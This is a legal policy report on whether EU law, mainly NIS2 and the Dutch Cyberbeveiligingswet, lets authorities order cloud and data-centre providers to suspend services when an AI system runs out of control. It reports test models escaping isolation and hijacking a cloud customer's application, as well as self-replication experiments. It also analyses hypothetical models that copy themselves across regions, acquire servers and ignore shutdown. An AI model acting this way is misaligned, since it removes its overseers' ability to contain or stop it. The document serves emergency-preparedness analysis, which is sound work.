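# Can the EU Order Cloud and Data-Centre Operators to Suspend Services in an Emergency?

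## What is a suspension order, and whom could it reach?

A suspension order is a binding order from a public authority requiring a provider to stop all or part of a service, whether for one customer, one region or a whole facility. Health inspectors can close kitchens and aviation authorities can ground aircraft in a similar way. It is less clear whether anyone in the European Union could do the same to a compute provider, meaning a company that supplies computing capacity to others, such as a cloud provider or data-centre operator. No single EU law covers the whole question. The powers that might apply are in separate laws on cybersecurity, online platforms, chip supply and market emergencies, which lawmakers wrote mostly to deal with hacked networks, illegal content and shortages.

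### The layers of a computing service

Typing a question into a chatbot sets off work in several companies at once. The bottom layer is a building with a power supply, cooling and network lines. In an arrangement called colocation, some data-centre operators rent out only floor space, electricity and a locked cage, and customers bring their own machines. The next layer is servers and, for AI, large numbers of specialised chips. This hardware may belong to the building's operator, a cloud company or a customer. The cloud platform is software that runs on the hardware, divides physical machines into virtual ones and rents them out through customer accounts. Cloud providers usually group their data centres into regions, and customers choose the region where their software will run.

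A tenant is a customer whose software runs on a compute provider's machines or in its building. The last party is the AI developer, the company that trained the model. The developer is sometimes the tenant, but often it is not, because anyone can download a model that its developer has published and run it on rented machines without the developer knowing.

The effect of an order depends on which of these companies receives it.

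| Layer | Who can carry out the order | What stops | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Data-centre operator | A room or the whole facility | Every tenant in the building, other cloud companies included |
| Hardware | Owner of the machines | Chosen servers or racks | Any tenant that shares those machines |
| Cloud platform | Cloud provider | One account, or a whole region | For an account, its holder and the holder's users; for a region, every customer in it |
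| Tenant | The customer | One application | The application's users |
| AI developer | The developer | One model, where the developer itself runs it | Everyone who uses the model through the developer |

An operator can cut the power to a building without knowing what runs inside. A cloud provider can close a single account without affecting other customers, but it must first know which account to close, and an incident in July 2026 suggests how hard that can be. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models it was testing got out of their isolated environment, and on 9 July one of them took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, an AI cloud platform. The application then became a base for further attacks. OpenAI was the developer, Modal the compute provider, and the customer a tenant with no part in the test. An order against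 the customer's account could have shut the intruder out, though it would also have stopped the customer's own work. But OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, when the company itself began stopping the test runs.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill outlined by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Export controls have already temporarily shut down one developer's model, Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Thezvi also notes that a model with open weights cannot have a kill switch. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer has published them, or an intruder has copied them to a machine elsewhere, the developer cannot shut down those copies, and the compute provider is the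 next company that might be able to.

Suspending a service also does not remove the software that ran on it. Whoever reopens a suspended account may restart the same program from the same disk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and argues that lifting containment before neutralisation is complete returns responders to where they started. The length of an order therefore matters as well as its target, because a power that lapses after a few days may end while copies of the system are still in storage.

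### Cloud and data-centre services in EU law

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022), defines these terms. Under Article 6, a cloud computing service is a digital service that gives customers remote access to a "scalable and elastic" pool of "shareable" computing resources. Customers must have "on-demand administration" of what they use, and the machines may be in several locations.

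The recitals, numbered passages that precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own, explain these terms. On-demand administration means that a customer can obtain server time or storage without any human action by the provider. This is convenient for businesses, but it also means that a program with a working account could rent itself more machines without any employee of the provider deciding to allow it. Elastic resources grow and shrink with the workload. Shareable resources serve many users from the same electronic equipment, with separate processing for each, so switching off a physical machine can affect unrelated users.

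The definition of a data centre service covers structures dedicated to housing, connecting and running IT and network equipment, together with the installations for power and environmental control. A colocation operator therefore provides a data centre service even if it sells no cloud service. The recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so on a plain reading an AI developer that trains models in its own data centre does not provide a data centre service.

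The same developer might still count as a cloud provider if it sells access to its models, because the recitals list software as a service (programs that customers use over the internet) as a form of cloud computing. This interpretation is based on the wording, and the service would also have to meet the rest of the definition, especially the requirement for an elastic pool of shareable computing resources.

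NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies. A large cloud or data-centre provider is an "essential entity", the more strictly regulated of the directive's two classes. Neither the cloud nor the data-centre definition depends on what customers run, so a company that hosts an AI system is classified the same way as one that hosts payroll software.

### Why the question arises for AI

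The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat computing power as the main point at which governments can intervene. They judge that shutting down a rogue system is relatively straightforward while it stays inside data centres, but perhaps not feasible once it has spread widely across personal computers. Gruetzemacher describes escalating responses, from measures confined to a single facility, through the shutdown of compute clusters or cloud regions, to measures affecting the electricity supply. Cloud providers matter in particular because a system might find a way to run on an outside provider's machines, where its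 developer could no longer unplug it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described this scenario in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Governments have done little to settle when they would step in. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

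Some specialists think the talk of rogue systems is overblown. In the same ABC News article, the computer scientist Vishal Misra argued that OpenAI's agents had done what their training rewarded, inside a badly secured test environment, and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the July break-in negligence. They may well be right about the cause. Whatever the cause, a server from which a program is breaking into other companies needs to be stopped, but the cause could matter if the law allows a suspension order only when somebody has breached a duty.

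A more serious limit on suspension orders is physical, because an order to a compute provider would not stop a model running on household devices. Anthropic expects that small models may within months be able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens, and it warned in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off.

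### Who makes and applies EU law

An EU regulation applies directly to companies in every member state. NIS2 is instead a directive, which sets a result that each state must reach by adopting its own legislation, a step called transposition. A cloud provider under Luxembourg's supervision is therefore subject to a Luxembourg statute, and what an official there may order depends partly on how the national parliament wrote it. States may also go further than NIS2 to achieve a higher level of cybersecurity, as long as they meet their other obligations under EU law.

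The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and, under some of them, supervises companies itself. The Council brings together ministers from the member states' governments and adopts most laws jointly with the elected Parliament. Some laws also let the ministers adopt a Council implementing act, a binding decision that applies an existing law to a case. National bodies do most everyday enforcement. Under NIS2, each member state designates one or more competent authorities, which supervise cloud and data-centre companies and can give them binding instructions.

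Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers that its members have given it in the treaties, and the states keep the rest. Every EU law needs a basis in a treaty article. NIS2 is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the sake of the internal market. An official who wants to halt a server because it endangers the public has to find the power to do so in an EU law with such a basis or in national law. National security remains each member state's sole responsibility under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union.

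### Five questions and a test case

How much a law would be worth in an emergency depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Whom does it bind? A law on online platforms may miss an operator that rents out nothing but floor space.
2. What triggers the power? It might be a security incident, a company's failure to meet its duties, or a crisis that some body must first declare.
3. Who decides? Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise four times in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the EU the decision may belong to a national regulator, the Commission or the Council, depending on the law.
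4. What may the decision-maker order? A right to demand information, or to have one customer's order filled before another's, is not yet a right to stop anything.
5. How fast does the order take effect, and what is the penalty for ignoring it? Of an American proposal to require a kill switch, thezvi remarks that a maximum fine of around $20 million a day is affordable for a company whose alternative is to take its model offline. A court order to comply would count for more.

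An answer may come from the text of the law, from an argument about how to interpret it, or from something an authority has done. A power can be valid even if nobody has used it against a cloud provider, but an interpretation that no court has examined may fail when it is first challenged.

Suppose an AI system is copying itself across rented servers in Ireland and the Netherlands. The cloud provider has its main establishment in Luxembourg, which under NIS2 means it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions there. Customers legitimately opened some of the accounts involved. This case is hypothetical, but such copying is no longer far-fetched. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), Anthropic found that the model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could carry out the whole copying process in simplified tests. Anthropic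 had removed some security steps for those tests, so they are weaker evidence about a well-defended cloud.

An order against the known accounts would do the least damage, but it would reach only the traced copies, and a program able to rent its own machines might have moved on by then. An order against both regions would also stop the untraced copies there, but it would suspend services for every other tenant, which could include hospitals and banks. Gruetzemacher expects few options between these two, since an incident too big for one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three.

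Legitimate accounts pose a difficulty under NIS2 that hardly arises with stolen ones. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If the customer's contract is in order, the bills are being paid and the program has not yet broken into anything, it is not obvious that an incident has occurred or that the provider has failed in any duty.

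## What can an authority order under NIS2?

Two provisions of NIS2 could support a suspension order. Article 32(5) lets a competent authority suspend a company's certification or authorisation. Article 32(4)(b) lets it issue a binding instruction to take specified measures, including measures to prevent or remedy an incident. Suspending a certification or authorisation would probably not stop any services, because cloud providers do not seem to need either one to operate. A binding instruction could well work against an AI system on hijacked servers, but it is a much weaker legal basis when the system runs on machines that its developer has lawfully rented.

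### Which providers are in the stricter class

Annex I of the directive lists cloud computing and data centre service providers under digital infrastructure, one of the sectors the EU regards as highly critical. Under Article 3, a company of a listed type is an essential entity if it is larger than a medium-sized enterprise under EU rules. This means it has at least 250 employees, or both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. The big cloud companies are far above these thresholds.

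A medium-sized provider is normally an "important entity", the class subject to lighter supervision under the directive. A member state can reclassify it as an "essential entity" if, for example, a disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety. Size depends on staff numbers and finances, not computing power, so an independent firm with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million starts as an important entity however many AI chips it owns.

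More providers may soon be classed as important rather than essential. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), size alone would make an Annex I company essential only if it exceeded the ceilings for a "small mid-cap". According to heise online's *Cybersecurity*, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The law firm McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* (2026) reports that the Commission is aiming for political agreement by early 2027, and states would then have a year to transpose the changes. The proposal leaves the enforcement articles unchanged, so a provider reclassified as important would face the weaker powers that already apply to that class.

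### The steps in Article 32

Article 32 sets the minimum powers that every state must give its competent authority over essential entities. Its supervisory powers let the authority inspect premises, make random checks, order audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand documents and data. The authority does not have to suspect a breach first. In an emergency, demanding data may be the most useful power, because the data could show which accounts a program is using. But the authority may ask only for what it needs to supervise the provider, and it must state its purpose.

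Paragraph 4 lists the measures an authority can take, the mildest of which is a warning. The authority can also issue binding instructions with deadlines, order a company to fix deficiencies or stop conduct that breaches the directive, and specify how and by when it must meet its duties to manage cybersecurity risks (Article 21) and report incidents (Article 23). It can make the company warn customers about a significant cyber threat, carry out an auditor's recommendations or publicise its own breaches. It can appoint a monitoring officer for a set period, and it can impose a fine or ask a court to do so. The list doesn't include an order to suspend a service, but it is only a minimum list, and "binding instructions" is a broad phrase.

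Authorities will often depend on the company to tell them that something is wrong. According to the *NIS2 Enforcement Tracker 2026* (2026) from Legiscope, a compliance-software company, a provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a notification within 72 hours. A program that copies itself could spread widely before the early warning is due.

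If warnings, instructions and orders to comply have no effect, paragraph 5 lets the authority set a final deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation covering some or all of the company's services, or ask the responsible body or a court to do so. It can also ask for the chief executive or legal representative to be temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions. Both measures must end once the company does what the authority required. Only the suspension is relevant to this report, because banning an executive does not stop a service.

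Before taking any measure under paragraph 4 or 5, the authority must weigh the factors in paragraph 7. These include how serious the breach is and how long it has lasted, the damage caused, the company's record, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to limit the damage and how well it cooperates. Damage includes effects on other services and the number of users affected. Some conduct always counts as serious, such as failing to remedy a significant incident, or deficiencies after a binding instruction. Nearly all these factors concern a company that has done something wrong. An official deciding within the hour whether to close a cloud region would find little in them about the innocent tenants there. The official would have to consider those tenants' interests under the general requirement in paragraph 1 that every measure be proportionate.

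Under paragraph 8, the authority must give detailed reasons, notify the company of its preliminary findings and allow a reasonable time for a response. It may skip the response time in "duly substantiated cases" where waiting would impede immediate action to prevent or respond to an incident. On a close reading, the exception covers only the response time, so even an urgent order needs reasons and some notice of the findings, though presumably these can be short. Under recital 126, an authority aware of a significant cyber threat or an imminent risk should be able to take immediate enforcement decisions.

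These powers let an authority order a company to act, but they don't let officials switch anything off themselves. If the company refuses, the power to take any more direct step has to come from national law.

### Important entities and the price of refusal

Article 33 gives authorities fewer powers over important entities. They supervise such a company only after evidence or information suggests a breach, and they cannot use several of the stronger measures.

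| Measure | Essential entity | Important entity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and audits | At any time | After signs of a breach |
| Binding instructions | Yes, with express mention of preventing or remedying an incident | Yes, but with no mention of incidents |
| Order to cease a breach | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring officer | Yes | Not listed |
| Suspension of a certification or authorisation | After a missed deadline | Not listed |
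| Temporary management ban | After a missed deadline | Not listed |
| Maximum fine that national law must allow | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The difference in the second row matters most for suspension orders. For an important entity, the text mentions binding instructions only alongside orders to remedy deficiencies or a breach. A company could therefore argue that the authority must find a fault before it can issue any instruction. The exception for urgent cases applies to important entities and helps the authority act faster, but it doesn't answer this objection.

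Fines under Article 34 punish companies after they have breached their duties to manage risks and report incidents. For a group with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, 2% is €2 billion. States may also provide for periodic penalty payments, which add up until the company ends its breach. Some states have introduced tougher penalties of their own. In Poland, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *NIS2 Directive finally implemented in Poland*, a company whose breach causes a direct and serious cyberthreat to national defence can be fined up to PLN 100 million.

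If a provider has secured its systems properly but refuses an instruction to cut off a tenant, the large fines in Article 34 may not apply unless the refusal is itself a failure to manage risk. The authority would then have to rely on whatever penalty its national law sets for disobeying an instruction.

### Suspending a permit that may not exist

Article 32(5)(a) allows the authority to suspend a certification or authorisation "concerning" a service, not the service itself. *NIS 2 Enforcement and Penalties*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the power in the same way.

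For some companies, suspending an authorisation also stops the service. Airlines, which are also in Annex I, cannot fly without an operating licence. NIS2 itself imposes no comparable licence on cloud providers. Article 27 requires them to register by submitting information that includes their contact details and IP address ranges, but they do not have to wait for approval, and the directive has no procedure for refusing or withdrawing a registration.

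Security certificates are a more likely candidate, and many providers hold one because customers ask for it. Certification would for now remain voluntary for businesses under the Commission's plans for a revised Cybersecurity Act, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes revised Cybersecurity Act to bolster EU cyber resilience*. A company doesn't need a voluntary certificate to operate, so if an authority suspended the certificate, the company might lose customers, but its servers and the AI system on them would keep running.

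Some certificates do control access to part of the market. In Italy, the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, qualifies cloud services for use by public bodies, according to LineaEDP's *Strategia Cloud Italia*. If ACN suspended that qualification, a provider could presumably lose its public customers, but an AI developer renting machines from the same provider would be unaffected.

This could change. NIS2 already allows the European Commission to make certificates compulsory for chosen categories of company, and the Commission's January proposal would let member states require a certificate covering a company's overall "cyber posture". If a state did so, its authority would have a certificate to suspend. The effect of a suspension would still be unclear, because the certificate is meant to demonstrate compliance with the risk-management duties and the proposal does not require a company without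 one to close. A provider that lost its certificate would be in breach of a national requirement, and the authority would be back to ordering it to remedy the breach. A state that wanted the suspension to stop the service would need to make the certificate a condition of operating.

Suspension would also be too slow to stop a program that copies itself in minutes, even if every cloud provider held a licence. Under recital 133, it is a last resort, for use only after the other enforcement measures "have been exhausted". An authority would first have to give an order, see it fail, set a deadline and wait for it to pass. The provision makes sense as a way to put pressure on a stubborn company, but it might never apply to one that cooperated and still could not control the program.

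### How far a binding instruction can go

Article 32(4)(b) has none of these delays. It covers "measures necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", with time limits set by the authority, and does not list which measures are permitted or forbidden. Elsewhere the directive defines incident handling to include actions that "contain" an incident. Disconnecting a compromised account is one of the most common forms of containment, and a provider's own security staff would do it first, without waiting for an order. It would be odd if an authority could instruct a provider to deal with an incident but could not require this step.

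An authority can probably instruct a provider that is not at fault, though the provider would have a respectable argument to the contrary. Recital 127 favours the provider because it describes the enforcement powers as powers for breaches of the directive's duties. But the article mentions preventing an incident separately from remedying an infringement, and other items on the same list already cover orders to end a breach. If every instruction required a breach, the words about incidents would add very little. Recital 126, which refers to immediate decisions in response to a threat, also fits better with a power that does not depend on fault.

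A stronger objection is that NIS2 exists largely to keep important services running, and it counts loss of availability among the harms that make an event an incident. An authority that closed a cloud region would inflict that harm on every tenant in it. The authority could reply that security work often sacrifices some availability to protect the rest, as when a hospital disconnects an infected ward from its network. That reply is convincing when the order suspends one account, but less so as the order cuts off more customers whom the incident hasn't affected, because it may then cause a larger outage than the incident would have.

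A provider could also point to paragraph 5, where the legislators attached deadlines and safeguards to the suspension of a permit because of its impact on users. An authority could easily avoid those safeguards if it could close the same service at once under paragraph 4. This argument is strong against an order to halt a whole business, but much weaker against an order to isolate the machines involved in a particular incident, which is a technical response rather than a punishment for defying the authority.

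Whether an instruction is valid then depends largely on whether it is "necessary" and proportionate. An instruction to close one tenant's account, where the provider can see that an intruder controls it, would very likely be valid. To close a whole region, the authority would have to show why it could not identify the accounts and why the program's spread threatened more harm than the outage. It would also have to consider intermediate measures, such as instructing the provider to cut suspicious outgoing traffic, or to block new rentals for a few hours so that a program could not order more machines while existing tenants kept working. A court would probably ask whether the authority had tried such measures before it closed the region.

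An instruction to shut down a whole data centre is the hardest to justify. A colocation operator cannot stop an individual program, but it can cut the power to one customer's racks, and an instruction limited to those racks might be proportionate. Shutting down the whole building would also cut off tenants with no connection to the incident. That seems unlikely to be necessary unless the operator could not separate the machines or the intruder had taken over the building's control systems.

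Tenants have few rights when an authority is deciding on an order. Paragraph 8 provides a hearing for the company that receives the order, but not for its customers, such as a hospital that would lose its servers. Recital 143 extends the right to an effective remedy to the recipients of an essential or important entity's services, so the hospital should be able to go to court afterwards. An authority considering a regional shutdown would therefore have to expect claims from tenants it had not heard.

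### Is a runaway AI system an incident?

All of this applies only if there is an incident to prevent or remedy. Article 6 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not it was intentional and whether a person or a program caused it.

Suppose an AI system steals a password and starts running copies of itself in a hospital's cloud account. It has changed what runs on the hospital's machines, which compromises their integrity, and it can probably read the hospital's data, which compromises confidentiality. This is an incident even if the hospital's website still works and nobody has noticed. The July break-in at Modal's customer was similar. A competent authority could instruct the provider to revoke the password, isolate the machines or close the account, and the only serious dispute would be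 over how much to shut down.

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 servers to run its own model, and the model stops following the developer's instructions but keeps running. From the provider's side, nothing has gone wrong. The servers are available, the stored data is what the customer's software wrote, and no outsider has gained access. The developer has lost control of its program, but control is not among the four properties in the definition. A system that used the servers to plan a fraud or design a pathogen could be extremely dangerous without compromising any data or service.

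The authority could still argue that the case falls within NIS2, but the strength of the argument would depend on the facts. If the model had deleted logs, changed its own permissions or locked its developer out, it would have compromised the integrity or availability of the developer's systems. If it had ordered extra servers with credentials that the developer never meant it to use, that would look a lot like unauthorised access, even though the servers were paid for. The argument would be much weaker if the model had only ignored an instruction to stop, while using only the access its developer gave it.

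Once the model breaks into another company, there is plainly an incident. But the incident is at the victim, and the machines that need to stop belong to a provider whose own service is intact. An authority could rely on three provisions to instruct the provider. Article 6 does not specify whose data or service the event must compromise, Article 32(4)(b) refers simply to "an incident", and Article 21 obliges providers to limit the impact of incidents on other services. The provider would argue that Article 32(1) ties enforcement to its own obligations, which concern the security of its systems and not the behaviour of its customers. That argument is weaker if the attack is still under way and the provider knows about it.

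The authority might not need to wait for the break-in, since it can also order measures to prevent an incident. The directive defines a significant cyber threat as one whose technical characteristics suggest that it could severely affect a company's systems or users by causing considerable damage. A model that has copied itself and is scanning other networks for weaknesses seems to qualify. If a model has only resisted shutdown, the authority would have to predict what the model will do next, with enough evidence to justify acting without first giving the provider time to respond.

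In the test case of a program spreading through Ireland and the Netherlands, the authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment could therefore act quickly against the hijacked accounts. To act against the legitimate accounts, it would need evidence of a coming attack or of misused credentials, and the copies of the program in those accounts would keep running in the meantime. The provider could close the legitimate accounts voluntarily under its terms of service, and probably would after a call from the authority. In many cases that would solve the practical problem without a suspension order.

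### Stricter national rules

Article 5 lets states go further than NIS2, including on enforcement. A parliament could write an express power to suspend a cloud service into its NIS2 statute, or define the trigger to cover a loss of control over an AI system. Draft wording in a Bundestag document would create a similar power over telecoms companies, letting Germany's cybersecurity office order them to send clean-up commands to systems infected with a named malicious program.

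The Commission's proposal would narrow Article 5. States could no longer add their own technical requirements for a type of company once the Commission has set detailed security requirements for it. As worded, this limit concerns what companies must do to manage their risks, so it does not seem to prevent a state from giving its authority stronger enforcement powers.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

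No NIS2 order or fine against a cloud or data-centre provider appears to have been made public by late 2026. Legiscope checked official sources for Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, France and Spain on 28 September and could not confirm a NIS2 fine against any named company. Its tracker does not cover the other 21 member states or confidential enforcement, so an authority may have instructed a provider in private. Several states had not yet fully transposed NIS2 into national law, including Ireland, where the government expects to finish by the end of 2026, according to The Record.

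Most of the visible activity has been to get companies to register. On 9 February 2026 the Czech authority sent more than 4,800 decisions designating companies as providers of regulated services, according to Kinstellar's *The Czech Cybersecurity Authority calls upon entities to notify their regulated services* (2026). Reed Smith's *NIS2 in Germany* (2026) reports that so few companies had met the German March deadline that the cybersecurity office told industry associations it expected the rest to register by 31 July. The Italian agency ACN (2026) describes its supervision and enforcement as gradual and risk-based.

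Romania seems to have gone furthest towards penalties. Gabriel Dinu, deputy director of its cybersecurity authority, said in September that the first sanctions for failing to register were in progress, at the lowest amounts available (Grosereanu, 2026, *Se scriu deja primele amenzi pentru firmele care nu respectă noile obligații*). He did not say how many companies were involved.

The closest cases come from data-protection law. webhosting.today's *GDPR fines are now landing on hosting companies directly* (2026) reports that the French regulator fined Mobius, a company that processed data for a client, €1 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The inquiry ran from November 2022 to December 2025, according to the same article. In October 2026 Sweden fined the IT supplier Miljödata SEK 1.8 million, apparently also under the GDPR, after intruders reached records on 2.2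 million people and moved through its systems undetected for three days, according to Rijo's *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (2026). Both fines were for past failures, and neither regulator had to decide whether a service should keep running. Under Article 35 of NIS2, a GDPR fine rules out a second fine for the same conduct, but a competent authority can still issue binding instructions to the company.

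## Which country decides when a provider works across borders?

NIS2 puts each cloud or data-centre provider under one country for the whole EU, the one where it has its main establishment. That country's competent authority also supervises the provider's services and machines in the other member states. An authority elsewhere can normally take enforcement measures against the provider only after receiving a request for help. In the test case, Luxembourg therefore decides, although the copies are running in Ireland and the Netherlands. One order can cover both regions, which is efficient if Luxembourg acts quickly and the provider obeys. The arrangement fails if the deciding country has no NIS2 law under which to give the order.

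### Finding the main establishment

Article 26 of the European Union directive gives jurisdiction over most companies to the state where they are established, and over telecoms companies to every state where they provide services. Cloud and data-centre providers fall under the jurisdiction of the state where they have their main establishment, which is determined by a three-step test.

1. It is the state where the company predominantly takes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risks.
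2. If nobody can determine that state, or the company takes those decisions outside the EU, it is the state where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations.
3. If that does not settle the matter either, it is the state where the company has its largest EU establishment by number of employees.

The location of the servers doesn't determine which country is responsible. If an American cloud company takes its security decisions in Seattle, no EU country qualifies under the first step. If its only European security operations centre is in Dublin, Ireland is responsible under the second step. If it splits that work evenly between Dublin, Warsaw and Madrid, the third step probably applies, and a large sales office in Munich could make Germany responsible for supervising the servers, even though nobody in that office has worked on them.

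An authority can usually look up which country decides. Providers must tell their national authority where their main establishment is, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, keeps a registry of these details that other authorities can consult on request. The registry leaves out the providers' IP address ranges, which stay with the national authority. An Irish official who sees an attack coming from a particular IP address would therefore have to identify the company another way before using the registry. The directive also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between states about where a company's main establishment is. In ordinary supervision, states could spend months settling this, but in an emergency they would need to have settled it beforehand.

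A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers services. That state then has jurisdiction, and its authority can address the representative instead of the provider. If the provider doesn't appoint a representative, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it for infringing the directive. But legal action over an infringement is different from an emergency instruction, and a representative without access to the machines can do little except pass an order on.

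### Asking another authority for help

Article 37 requires authorities to cooperate when a provider serves several states or has its systems in a different state from its customers. An authority that takes measures must inform and consult its counterparts through each state's single point of contact, a liaison office for cross-border cases. It may ask another authority to take supervisory or enforcement measures. An authority that receives a substantiated request must help in proportion to its resources.

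The duty to consult probably does not give other authorities a veto. It concerns measures "taken" and includes no waiting period or right of approval. Luxembourg's authority could presumably issue an urgent instruction and call its Irish and Dutch counterparts within the same hour. When there is time, though, the word "consult" suggests that the other authorities should be able to comment while the measure can still be changed.

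The authority that receives a request can refuse it on three grounds:

- It does not have the competence to provide the help.
- The help is not proportionate to its supervisory tasks.
- The request concerns information or activities that would harm the state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence.

The third ground could matter if, for example, the Dutch defence ministry rented servers in the affected region. Before refusing, the authority must consult the other authorities concerned, as well as the Commission and ENISA if one of the states asks. Neither the Commission nor ENISA can overrule the refusal. Article 37 sets no deadline for answering a request, so a slow reply could be as bad as a refusal when a program spreads in minutes.

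Once a state has received a request, Article 26(5) allows it to take appropriate supervisory and enforcement measures against a provider that offers services or has a system on its territory, but only "within the limits of that request". A request to isolate 40 named servers would not justify closing a region, and it might not even cover another server to which the program had since moved. Luxembourg would do better to describe the program and ask for any machine running it to be isolated. Article 26(5) does not seem to rule out such a request, provided that the measures stay proportionate.

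### The test case in three countries

Suppose the provider tells the Luxembourg authority that a program is copying itself through hijacked accounts in its Irish and Dutch regions. The authority can give the provider a binding instruction to isolate the machines in both. The company's staff can probably do this from Luxembourg, without entering a building abroad. Article 26 gives Luxembourg jurisdiction over the provider, not just over its premises in Luxembourg, and a power that stopped at the border would defeat the purpose of having a single supervisor. For accounts that customers opened legitimately, Luxembourg would find it as hard to decide what counts as an incident as it would in a domestic case.

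Luxembourg needs help from abroad if the provider refuses, or if the program has locked the provider's staff out of their own management systems, because somebody then has to go to the machines.

In the Netherlands, that decision would fall to the Minister of Economic Affairs, the competent authority for digital infrastructure. The *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (Staatsblad, 2026), the Dutch NIS2 law, applies its cloud-provider duties only to companies with their main establishment or representative in the Netherlands. Under Article 60, the minister can take enforcement measures against any other cloud provider only after a substantiated request from the authority with jurisdiction over it. This is narrower than NIS2, which does not specify who must send the request. If a provider is under Luxembourg's jurisdiction, for example, the minister could act on a request from Luxembourg but not on one from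 Ireland.

The Dutch law allows the minister to give an essential entity a binding instruction or impose a *last onder bestuursdwang*, an order that the authority can carry out itself if the company fails to comply. NIS2 has no equivalent of this second power, which would in principle let Dutch officials send a technician to disconnect the machines.

A provider could contest such an order. Under the Dutch wording, both powers serve to secure compliance with the law, and the article on binding instructions omits the directive's reference to measures that prevent or remedy an incident. The minister would therefore have to connect the order to one of the provider's duties, most naturally the duty to limit the effects of incidents on customers and other services. That is harder if the provider has done everything it reasonably could. The provider could also object that these powers enforce a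 Dutch statute whose duties do not apply to a company based in Luxembourg. This objection looks weak, because Article 60 expressly permits enforcement measures against foreign providers and would achieve little if the minister had no powers to use.

If the Dutch authorities discover the copies first, they can ask Luxembourg to act or to send them a request that would let them act themselves. If Luxembourg finds the evidence too weak, the Dutch authorities cannot proceed against the cloud provider under NIS2, but they may be able to turn to other companies. The cloud provider might rent space from a separate data-centre operator with its main establishment in the Netherlands. The minister supervises that operator directly and could try ordering it to cut the power to the cloud provider's racks. Dutch rules also apply to every telecoms company that offers services in the country, so the minister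 might instruct a network operator to block the program's traffic. Both measures are cruder than closing accounts, and blocking traffic would leave the copies running.

The table shows what each authority could do under NIS2 in late 2026, assuming Luxembourg has its law in place. It leaves out other national powers.

| Authority | Cloud provider, on its own initiative | Cloud provider, at Luxembourg's request | Separate data-centre operator with its main establishment in that country |
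|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Yes, for machines in all three countries | Not needed | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | Yes, within the limits of the request | Yes |
| Ireland | No | Not until its law is in force | Not until its law is in force |

### Countries without a NIS2 law

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2 (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). Most missed the deadline, and in November 2024 the Commission sent formal notices to 23 states (European Commission, *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*, 2024). By August 2025 eight states still had no law (Euronews, *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*, 2025). On 8 July 2026 the Commission announced that it was taking four of those eight, Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, to the Court of Justice. It is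 asking the Court for a lump sum and for daily penalties until each state has notified complete transposition (European Commission, *July infringements package*, 2026).

The Netherlands was nearly finished by then. Its Senate had approved the law, which covers more than 8,000 organisations, the day before, according to Digital Government's *Dutch Senate approves cyber laws set to take effect this summer* (2026). Digital Government's *Cbw and Wwke enter into force today* (2026) confirms that the law took effect on 15 August. The daily penalties should therefore no longer matter for the Netherlands once it notifies the Commission, although the Court could still impose a lump sum for the delay.

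Ireland was still working on its National Cyber Security Bill in late 2026. The bill would designate the competent authorities and give the National Cyber Security Centre a statutory basis, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Concerns on ‘bulk collection’ of data in bill* (2025). Two civil-liberties groups told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that parts of the draft went beyond NIS2 and could affect privacy. On supervision and enforcement, the draft largely follows the directive's minimum standards, according to the law firm Philip Lee's commentary *Recent observations on the National Cyber Security Bill 2024 & NIS2* (2025). So once the bill is law, an Irish authority should have at least the powers in Articles 32 and 33. Like Ireland, France and Spain had not notified complete transposition in July.

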